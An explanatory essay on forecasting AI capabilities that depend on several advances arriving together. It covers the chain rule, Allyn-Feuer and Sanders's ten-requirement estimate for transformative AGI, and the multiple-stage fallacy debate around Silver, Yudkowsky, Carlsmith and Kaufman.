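# Forecasting AI capabilities that need several independent advances to arrive together

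## What it means for a capability to depend on several advances

Some artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities require several separate advances to be in place at once. One example is an AI agent that a company could leave alone for weeks to do routine work such as paying invoices, reconciling accounts, reordering stock, and writing to suppliers. The agent would need a memory that lasts the whole period, competence with the company's software, the ability to recover from its own mistakes, and a low enough price. Forecasters disagree about how to estimate when such an agent will arrive. Some estimate each requirement separately and combine the estimates, while others judge the capability as a whole, often by extending a measured trend.

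The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own process and tool use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that the system works with little or no human oversight.

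A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and by itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers surround it with software called a harness or scaffold. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the resulting loop. The agent observes its environment, retrieves what is relevant from memory, proposes an action, passes it through checks, and then carries it out with a tool, such as a database query. The result changes both the environment and the memory, and the loop repeats, thousands of times for long jobs.

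### An agent left alone for weeks

Suppose first that the company's agent has everything except memory. Agents already in use are close to this. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes them as working through one episode and stopping, and a person has to carry anything worth remembering into the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a bigger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) does not solve the problem if every session starts blank.

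Faulty memory also does damage. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, in which language models run a simulated online shop for 365 days. In one run, the agent wrongly concluded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285, and it stopped filling empty places in the shop's listings. It had 83 days left, and it corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

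An agent with perfect memory but no competence with tools would know every supplier's terms and still be unable to get a payment form accepted. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ordinary ways early agents failed: a command in the wrong format, a missed observation, or a failed tool call. Any of these could derail an entire task.

Without error recovery, good memory can make matters worse, because the agent remembers its mistakes and acts on them. In another of the simulated shops in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. Each product drew its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The agent kept this belief for most of the year, and its shop shrank from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322.

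Price is as decisive as the other three requirements, because a company will not use an agent that costs more than the clerk it would replace, even if the agent does everything correctly. Price is also hard to separate from the other requirements, since an agent that recovers poorly from errors can become expensive to run. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case that Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant documented at an unnamed financial company. An agent reconciling the company's ledger came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent kept trying, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

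### Enablers, thresholds and arrival times

An enabler is one of the separate advances that a capability requires. Each enabler needs a threshold, the level at which it counts as good enough. Its arrival time is the date it first reaches that level.

The choice of threshold can move an arrival time by years. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with a simulated customer, reports separate scores for goal, process and protection, along with a strict score. It also reports how often an agent completes a task in every one of several repeated runs, which is a harder test than the average run. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, with random failures, will succeed in all three of three runs only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the company's threshold is 80%, the same agent passes on the average run but falls short when it must succeed in all three.

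Once the thresholds are fixed, and if every enabler really is required, the whole capability arrives no earlier than the last of them:

T(whole) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

If tool use is good enough in 2026, memory in 2027, cost in 2028 and error recovery in 2029, nobody has the complete agent before 2029. Faster progress on memory would not bring that date forward. Forecasters do not know beforehand which enabler will come last, and this uncertainty pushes the expected date back. Suppose two enablers are each equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2030, independently of each other. The average date for each is 2029. But the later of the two arrives in 2030 in three cases out of four, so the average date for having both is 2029.5, half a year later than for either alone.

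One reason the formula uses "no earlier than" rather than "at the same time as" is that a single system has to meet all the thresholds. If one model is cheap but makes mistakes and another is accurate but expensive, the company can use neither. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the setup that earned the most on average had results that varied between runs by 55% of their mean, while the steadiest setup varied by 3% and earned about a third less.

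The other reason is that parts that work separately may not work together. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave language models a simulated software company to run for 500 days, with $1 million in cash and 34 tools. Most of the agents could issue valid commands and query the company's databases, but most still went bankrupt or lost money. Only three models finished above the starting sum even in their best run, and none did as well as a simple program following fixed rules. These were models from mid-2026, so the scores will soon be out of date. A forecaster could legitimately add "the parts work together" to the list of enablers, but that item is almost as hard to estimate as the whole capability.

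### The chain rule

Since arrival times are uncertain, forecasters usually fix a date and ask how probable it is that every enabler will have arrived by then. Take the end of 2028, and assume that tool use is already good enough. Let A be the event that memory has reached its threshold by that date, B the same for error recovery, and C the same for cost. The probability that all three happen is their joint probability, and the chain rule gives it:

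P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities. P(B given A) is the chance that error recovery arrives in time if memory does. As an invented example, if P(A) is 80%, P(B given A) is 75%, and P(C given A and B) is 90%, the joint probability is 80% × 75% × 90% = 54%.

This rule is a theorem that holds however the enablers are connected and in whatever order the forecaster takes them. Nobody in the dispute rejects it, but they disagree about whether people can supply sensible numbers for it and whether the list of enablers is right.

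Plain multiplication, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is a special case that gives the right answer when the events are independent. In the example, independence would mean that the arrival of memory doesn't change the probability of error recovery, and the arrival of both doesn't change the probability of low cost. Suppose error recovery has a 65% chance on its own and low cost a 70% chance. Plain multiplication then gives 36%, compared with 54% from the chain rule. For real advances, the size of the gap depends on whether they share a cause. In either calculation, the capability can't be more probable than its least probable enabler, which here is error recovery at 65%.

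### Necessary, tradeable and bypassable requirements

The chain rule starts from a given list of enablers, and such lists tend to mix different kinds of requirements. Some are strictly necessary. For example, an agent that cannot act on the company's systems cannot pay an invoice, no matter how cheap it is or how much it remembers.

Other advances can be traded against one another. Xu describes several ways to use extra computing to increase reliability: running the model again and comparing the answers, ranking several candidate actions, or backing up and searching for another route. None of these requires retraining, but all of them add expense and delay. Suppose an agent handles a record correctly 90% of the time, and the company runs it three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, accuracy rises to about 97% at three times the price. A model that repeats its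 mistakes will gain less. Because extra runs can make up for lower reliability, it makes little sense to forecast separate dates for reliability and low cost. The company needs enough reliability at a price it can afford, and a fall in price can deliver that without any advance in the model's own reliability.

A requirement can also be bypassed when another component serves the same purpose. Memory is the obvious candidate, because the harness can keep records for the model. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, a minimal one and one with built-in memory, planning, code execution and reusable procedures. The richer harness raised final assets by 53% on average and helped seven of the eight models. Because that harness added all these features at once, the experiment cannot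 isolate what memory contributed, but it does show that a forecaster who waits for better models may be watching the wrong component. Even the best combination of model and harness earned only 27% of what three human beginners averaged.

Error recovery can also be bypassed. Churchill's remedy for the runaway ledger agent is a hard spending limit that stops the agent before its next paid call and calls in a human. This would have saved most of the $50,000. But each intervention makes the agent less autonomous, and a company that relies on them has a different and easier capability than the one forecast.

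If a capability can use either the model's own memory (B) or a harness that keeps records (B′), the right factor in the chain is the probability of B or B′, which is at least as high as the probability of B. Forecasters will therefore tend to underestimate the capability's probability if they treat a bypassable requirement as necessary, and will overestimate it if they omit a real requirement.

### The two families of method

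Conjunctive decomposition means estimating the probability that each enabler will be met and combining the estimates into the probability that all of them will be. Forecasters who use it must write down the enablers, their thresholds and the conditional probabilities, so other people can challenge each one separately.

Holistic judgment forecasts the capability as a whole, without estimating each enabler separately. The term covers methods that have little else in common. An engineer who has built agents for years might put the date at "around 2030". An analyst might plot the length of the tasks that agents have completed, year by year, and extend the line, which is trend extrapolation. Someone else might ask how long comparable technologies took. The engineer relies on an impression of how the obstacles fit together, while the analyst relies on a record of past results, which already reflect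 how those obstacles combined. Evidence that experts' hunches are poor is therefore not evidence against extending a trend, or vice versa.

Forecasters usually predict a date by giving a median and an interval. For example, "median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to 2040" means that the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after it, with a 10% chance that it arrives before 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2040 or never. The interval often extends further after the median than before it, because a project can be delayed by much more than it can be sped up.

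Once outcomes are known, forecasts can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet. The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The 54% forecast in the example above would score about 0.21 if all the enablers arrived by the end of 2028, and about 0.29 if they did not. One such result is very weak evidence about whether 54% was a good estimate. Comparing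 two methods requires many forecasts, and capabilities that need several advances do not come along often.

The forecasting methods disagree on several questions that evidence can at least narrow. Do the advances an AI agent depends on happen separately, or does a common cause, such as more computing power, drive them all? Does splitting a forecast into parts make it more accurate, or only add errors? Were past technologies that needed several advances held up by a single slow one, and could anyone at the time have identified it? Have agents' memory, tool use, error recovery and cost improved together? Which method has been more accurate in AI forecasts whose target dates have passed?

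## The case for multiplying the probabilities of separate requirements

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) by asking people to choose between two bets. One was on a simple event, such as drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on a run of successes, such as drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back after each draw. Most people chose the run, even though its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, slightly lower than the simple event's 50%.

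The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. A forecaster who thinks each of seven advances is very likely can make the same mistake and conclude that all seven are likely to happen together. But Bar-Hillel also found the opposite mistake. People preferred the 50% bet to a bet with a 52% chance of winning, which was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was only 10% red. So people also underestimate the chance of reaching a goal when any of several routes would be enough, and a forecaster who only lists requirements corrects the first error but not the second.

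Professionals make a related mistake. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Analysts also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

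The invasion gives the diplomatic break a cause, which makes the story easier to believe even though it adds a condition. Each analyst saw only one version, so no individual analyst contradicted himself, and nobody can estimate probabilities below 1% very precisely. The two experiments show the direction in which unaided judgment tends to err, and that professional experience doesn't correct the error, but they don't measure how large it is among technology forecasters.

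A good story about AI doing most of the world's work by 2040 has the same structure as the Polish invasion scenario. Each development explains the next, and the writer has little reason to mention electricity supply or the price of a robot's hands. Anyone who lists the requirements has to consider both, and can also check whether her estimates are consistent. A person who gives 50% to an outcome with ten requirements must give each of them about 93% on average, assuming the earlier ones have been met. If she would give several of them only 60%, either her 50% is too high or some of the requirements don't belong on the list.

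### Ten requirements for transformative AGI

The most thorough attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders had a doctorate in semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI, and had placed well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

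The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already deployed at scale, including in physical jobs, for under $25 an hour. They called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AI that matches human intelligence but is expensive, or is cheap but uneven in its abilities. Transformative AGI is a far more demanding target than an agent that handles a company's invoices.

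They then listed ten requirements and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it.

| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% | 1.1% |
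| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

None of these numbers is extreme, and the smallest is 16%. The product is still 0.4%, which surprised the two of them as well.

The 60% for algorithms rests largely on past disappointments. Self-driving cars and automated radiology had taken much longer than experts predicted, robots still walked badly, and after a decade of work nobody could make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl or eat. The 40% for fast learning is based on the 20 to 30 years of practice and feedback people need to become chemists or lawyers. An AGI that appeared just before 2043 and learned at the same pace would be ready around 2073, so someone has to find a faster way for it to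 learn. The pair allowed $10 of the hourly budget for robots, which means a machine that lasts 20,000 hours can cost at most $200,000. The world would need about 40 million new ones a year.

Most of the probabilities for derailment by wars and other disasters are the chance of the event multiplied by the chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline. The pair estimated a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would cause too long a delay, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. They estimated a 10% chance of a depression and assumed that half of depressions would cause too long a delay.

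Their handling of chips and power is the best example of the method, because it shows that conjunctive decomposition doesn't have to treat requirements as independent. Factories cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, and the pair considered seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. Averaged over these levels, the chance of making enough wafers was 51% and the chance of generating enough power was 57%. Multiplying these averages would give 29%. But both requirements depend on how much computing AGI needs, which is unknown, so they will probably both be easy to meet or both be hard. The pair therefore combined the chances level by level and got 46%.

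### Where the 16% comes from

The lowest probability in the table is for the cost of inference, which means running a trained model. The estimate starts from how much computation the human brain does. Earlier researchers had suggested this might be as little as 10¹⁵ FLOPS (floating-point operations, or basic calculations, per second). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the figure to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. They added about three orders of magnitude because, in one experiment, it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron, and two more because a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire.

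They then estimated the cost of that much computing. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS. They assumed it would rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale, although the cheapest cloud price they found was $4.76. At $2.50, matching a brain's computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Getting below $25 would take an improvement of at least four or five orders of magnitude. That could come from cheaper computing, an AGI that needs less computing than a brain does, or both.

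The forecasters based their estimate for cheaper computing on past improvements. Performance per dollar rose by about 27% a year from Nvidia's previous chip to the H100, and fifteen more years at that rate would give a 38-fold gain. They put 50% on a tenfold improvement, 40% on a hundredfold one, 6% on a thousandfold one, and 2% on each of the two extremes. They nearly ruled out a replacement for the silicon transistor because six major improvements to transistors each took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters can use this kind of historical evidence only if they split the question into separate requirements.

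They had almost no evidence about how much computing would be needed, so they put a 10% probability on each of ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to a hundred thousand brains.

Combining five levels of hardware with ten levels of need gives a grid of fifty cells. Running an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS on hardware a hundred times better than the H100 would cost $2.50 an hour. That cell has a probability of 10% × 40% = 4%. The cells below $25 an hour add up to 15.6%, which the pair rounded to 16%.

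The grid is coarser than the result suggests. Several cells come to almost exactly $25 on the pair's own figures, including the one for 10¹⁷ FLOPS and a tenfold hardware gain, which has a probability of 5%. The count excludes all of these cells. Including them would raise the estimate from 16% to about 26% and the final product from 0.4% to about 0.64%. That difference hardly matters to someone who believes the answer is under 1%. Spreading the probability evenly over ten levels of required computing power matters much more, because it assigns an 80% probability to AGI needing at least a thousandth of the pair's estimate for a brain.

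### Two errors they tried to avoid

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. They say this number can be misleading if the forecaster overlooks other paths to the same outcome or uses unconditional probabilities where the calculation needs conditional ones.

They say they kept the requirements general to allow for other paths, and tied themselves to only one technology, silicon chips running on electricity. They also point out that their probabilities are conditional on a world already heading for AGI. In that world they expected companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but also more regulation, a greater risk of war and more engineered pandemics.

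They also estimated probabilities for the same list for 2100. They dropped the learning requirement and put most of the others between 85% and 99%, which gave a product of 41%. This answers the complaint that the method can only produce tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers for 2043 are right.

### What critics said about the list

The pair posted the paper online and argued with readers at length. Some readers called the whole approach a multiple-stage fallacy, but the objections to particular entries were more useful.

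One critic doubted that all ten requirements were necessary. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. Assuming that each quantity must be above its own average gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms need less computing, and a cleverer AI can manage with a clumsier robot. The two forecasters replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. They had, but conditioning gives the correct probability that all ten things happen without making all ten necessary. The inference grid does let better algorithms compensate for weaker hardware, so the critic's point applies to trade-offs between entries.

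The requirement for fast learning drew the most doubt. Thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once and pool what they learn, so a slow learner might still be ready in a year or two. The pair answered that some feedback comes only from the real world, slowly and at great expense, as the makers of self-driving cars had discovered. Sanders found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by massive trial and error on children. He was open to a higher probability for this requirement, but not 100%. That seems fair for swimming lessons, but it is unclear how much of the economy depends on similarly slow feedback.

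Other readers accepted the list but thought the pair had not fully conditioned the probabilities on the other requirements being met. The 10% chance of a depression came from the historical rate, but the calculation assumes a world close to having cheap machine labour and investing enormous sums in it. The war estimate relied on Taiwan's dominance of advanced chipmaking, even though an earlier line in the table assumes a massive expansion of world chip production, which would probably mean more factories elsewhere. The pair called this a great criticism and said they might have been too anchored to where factories are today.

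Timing was also a problem. By the pair's figures, the five technical requirements have a 1% chance of all being in place by 2043. If they are met by then, it will probably be shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for a war to interfere. The pair explained that they meant a derailment before AGI arrives, in a world that would otherwise have reached it. This is coherent, but it makes the last five entries adjustments to the first five rather than later events.

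The most damaging objection was that the list counts surprises that would delay AGI but leaves out those that would speed it up. It includes war, depression and pandemics, but not an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. One critic gave each of these three a 5% chance of bringing AGI back on schedule when it would otherwise be late, which raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total would be around 3%.

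The 5% figures were invented, and the critic allowed that getting a world that is decades behind back on schedule is harder than delaying one that is barely on time. But the pair agreed that they had not explicitly given those scenarios any probability, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it leads to much higher numbers. This is a large concession because it means the 0.4% depends on which surprises they chose to list.

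### The technical requirements in late 2026

Nobody has yet built AGI by the contest's definition, and sixteen years remain, but the evidence behind the five technical requirements has changed a good deal.

**Algorithms.** In 2023 the pair noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could not learn continuously and had little ability to plan, reflect or search. Newer models do plan and search, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Continuous learning is still a weakness. Some of the pair's cautionary examples have weakened. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, and a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, but hospitals still hire radiologists. An estimate of 60% now looks low.

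The paper sketches three possible shortcuts to fast learning: simulated practice, huge records of human activity, and many copies learning in parallel. AI companies now use all three, and their models learn programming in months of training, while a person needs years. Fast learning is much less certain for skilled physical work and for jobs in which feedback takes years, and the definition covers nearly all jobs.

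By a rough calculation, current models need far less computing power to run than the grid assumes. A language model does about two calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A very large model that used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, a fiftieth of the grid's lowest level of 10¹⁶. At the pair's own 2023 price, it would cost about 50 cents an hour to run.

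Actual running costs are higher because chips sit partly idle while waiting for data, and long documents require more computing. But even a thirtyfold increase would only bring the cost to $15 an hour. If AGI is a more capable relative of today's models, the chance of meeting the price requirement is much higher than 16%, but if it takes a thousand copies checking one another's work to replace one reliable employee, the cost is $500 an hour and the requirement isn't met. The main uncertainty is therefore how much computing is needed for reliable work, and the brain is a poor guide to that amount.

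The price of robots looks like less of an obstacle than it did. The Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid for $16,000 in 2024, far below the $200,000 ceiling. But the robot cannot do most manual jobs, and manufacturers are far from making 40 million robots a year.

The pair estimated that Nvidia was earning about $16 billion a year from data centres in early 2023. They called its growth of 50% a year "blistering" and thought it aggressive to assume that it would last. Nvidia's data-centre business has since grown much faster. Growth of 50% a year would have multiplied the 2023 figure by less than five by late 2026. As a rough illustration, the actual multiple is assumed here to be 27.

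Nvidia's revenue has grown faster than its output of silicon, since it now charges more per chip and sells more equipment around it. If we also assume that revenue per wafer has tripled, output has grown ninefold, from the pair's estimate of 20,000 wafers a year to about 180,000. That is nearly the 200,000 a year they thought would be needed in the late 2030s if AGI takes a million wafers. If it takes ten million, the requirement is 2 million a year, about as many wafers as the whole industry made on its most advanced lines in 2022. Nvidia was able to grow this quickly partly by taking over capacity that had made chips for phones and laptops, as the pair foresaw. Further growth will eventually require new factories, which take three to five years to build.

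Power supply would have to grow more. The largest AI data centres now need roughly a gigawatt, about the output of one large power station, while the paper's middle case requires a hundred such stations.

### The product with revised inputs

The table below replaces only the five technical estimates. The new numbers are illustrative. They are based on the evidence above, but another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

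| Requirement | 2023 estimate | Illustrative, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 75% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 60% |
| Robots | 60% | 70% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 70% |
| The five possible derailments and delays together | 38% | 38% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **6.7%** |

The result, 6.7%, is about seventeen times the original and still below the range that the contest's judges gave in 2023. Inference cost accounts for the largest part of the change, nearly a factor of four. One merit of the method is that anyone who disagrees with the 6.7% can see which number to dispute.

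Stricter conditioning would raise the product again. If suitable algorithms do arrive, they will probably descend from current models, which already learn quickly and run cheaply. A forecaster who agrees might put fast learning at 90% and low running costs at 85%, given the algorithms, which would bring the product to 11%.

Even with all five technical requirements at 100%, the total would be only 38%, because the pair's estimates for regulation, war and the other interruptions would remain. Anyone who wants a higher figure has to dispute those estimates, and the pair agreed that this part of their list left out the surprises that would help.

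## The case against multiplying stages

Some readers dismissed Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate as a "multiple-stage fallacy". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error in March 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. A forecaster lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a small number. Yudkowsky thought people could make almost any event look unlikely this way, including events that go on to happen. He said he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to.

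His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which forecast Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver, the statistician who founded the election site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that Trump would have to survive a crowded early field, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of his rivals, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 2%.

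### What the later odds showed

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and traders on prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but he won the nomination.

The gap suggests that 50% was too low for the last two stages, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The traders knew how large Trump's lead was and which rivals had dropped out, while in August Silver had to average over every way Trump could survive the first four stages, including narrow escapes that would have left him weak. Even with a 74% chance of passing the last two stages, 50% for each of the first four gives a forecast of only 4.6%. To reach 12%, Silver would also have needed about 63% for each of those four stages.

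Trump's nomination counts against the 2% forecast, because it was six times as probable on an estimate of 12%. But one such result can't refute the forecast, since one in fifty events given a 2% chance should happen.

Silver's forecast also had faults unrelated to multiplying. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), Silver thought the biggest problem was that his team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model. The team had also compared Trump with earlier candidates whose campaigns had collapsed, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. This holistic method gave the same low answer as the six stages. In early January 2016, Silver was still giving Trump only 12 or 13%. At least four stages lay ahead, so his own formula would have given 6% at most.

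Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, blamed Silver for going beyond the data. Wang ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, and his polls-only method was working well by January. He was also suspicious of Silver's later view that the right starting estimate had been 10 to 12%. That number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and Wang doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. But in *Did data journalism lose* Wang acknowledged that in July 2015 Trump might have been another candidate whose support would soon fade. A low estimate in August was therefore defensible, and we can't tell from this case how much of the error came from multiplying.

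### Failing to condition on earlier success

Each probability in the chain rule is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when Silver should have pictured a candidate who had already won several states.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one candidate in ten is an exceptional campaigner who passes each of six stages with a probability of 90%, that the others pass each stage with a probability of 45%, and that nobody can tell at the start which kind a candidate is. The chance of passing any one stage, taken by itself, is 49.5%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.5%. But an exceptional candidate gets through all six stages 53% of the time and an ordinary one 0.8% of the time, so the true probability is 10% × 53% + 90% × 0.8%,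 or about 6%, which is four times as high. Most of the candidates who survive four stages are exceptional, so a survivor's chance of passing the last two is 59%, compared with the 25% that multiplying 49.5% by itself would give.

Knowing the rule may not be enough. Yudkowsky argued that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. He cited no experiments, but economists have since tested something close to this. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found that people treat hypothetical information as less informative than they should. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) reviews similar results. In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa, a committee member's vote mattered only if the others were split, and such a split carried useful information. Most members ignored that information when they had to imagine the split, but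 did much better when they saw the other votes first. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker found that traders drew information from an actual price but not from a hypothetical one.

These were short problems with known answers. They support Yudkowsky's view of which way people err, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how far to raise her estimate of the fourth stage in a forecast about 2030.

### Reluctance to go near 100%

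Yudkowsky's other psychological claim was that people prefer middling probabilities. If six stages each deserve 80%, their joint probability is 26%, but a forecaster who shades each one down to 70% gets 12%. The more stages there are, the closer each probability has to be to 100% to avoid a low product. With 24 stages, 95% for each gives only 29%, and a forecaster who believes the whole has a 90% chance must give each stage about 99.6%.

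High probabilities for individual stages can seem overconfident even when they are right. The market's 74% chance of Trump winning the nomination corresponded to roughly a 90% chance that he would get enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win at the convention. Yudkowsky asked how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market behind them.

His colleague Nate Soares made the same charge against a forecast about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) used six premises to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. An appendix gave a version with three premises. Soares pointed out that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at every stage.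 Assigning 50% to every stage gives 1.6% with six stages and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

Soares then tried both versions himself. His probabilities for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six gave 69%. The longer list lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by eight points. Carlsmith's answer on the same three premises was 5%, so most of the gap between the two men seems to come from their different beliefs about AI. Soares agreed that a gap this large implied a significant disagreement about AI itself, though he still worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were mostly a product of the method.

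It is also unclear whether forecasters usually estimate each stage too low. Silver's six identical 50% figures look like an example, but people are often overconfident, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of six stages that deserve 80% gets a final probability of 53% instead of 26%. Whether multiplying stages gives answers that are too low or too high depends on which mistake forecasters make more often.

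### Routes that skip a stage

A product of stages gives the probability that the outcome arrives by one particular route. The full probability is

P(outcome) = P(all stages) + P(not all stages) × P(outcome given not all stages)

Suppose that when at least one stage fails, the outcome still has a 10% chance of happening some other way. Including that chance raises a joint probability of 26% to about a third, and one of 1.6% to 11%, about seven times the original figure. Leaving out other routes therefore matters most when the product of the stages is tiny, which is also when the result is most striking.

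Yudkowsky didn't think this error had been critical in Silver's case. One stage turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention. But a forecaster could handle that by giving that stage a probability near 100% once a candidate has enough delegates. Soares thought catastrophe could come in ways that violated one of Carlsmith's premises, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up close to half of the danger. If they had made up half, his 5% estimate would have become 10%.

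### Kaufman's cryonics estimates

The chain rule still holds, and some defenders of decomposition refer jokingly to a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Multiplying a hundred stages gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. For example, if the jelly beans in a jar are all the same colour, with red, green and blue equally likely, the probability of drawing a hundred blue beans is one in three. The chain rule gives exactly that, because after the first blue bean every later factor is 100%.

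The fullest defence in practice came from Jeff Kaufman, whose work Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman was deciding whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that future technology can revive the person. His friends' guesses at the chance of success ran from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, and nobody gave reasons. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (Kaufman, 2011) therefore lists about thirty things that could go wrong. Before he started the list, Kaufman worked out that he would sign up if the chance of success was better than 1 in 33.

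Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered Yudkowsky point by point. A footnote in his original estimate had said that each probability assumed the earlier steps had gone well. For example, the risk that his cryonics company would go bankrupt covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He also saw no important alternative to the route he had listed, in which engineers copy the brain into a computer. He gave reviving the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect it from ice damage are toxic. He admitted that his first version had put a 75% chance of failure into catch-all entries labelled "other", but said he had since corrected this. He had no motive to pad the list, since he wanted cryonics to work. He conceded only that it is hard to reason fully as if earlier steps had succeeded, and that this was a reason to trust such forecasts less.

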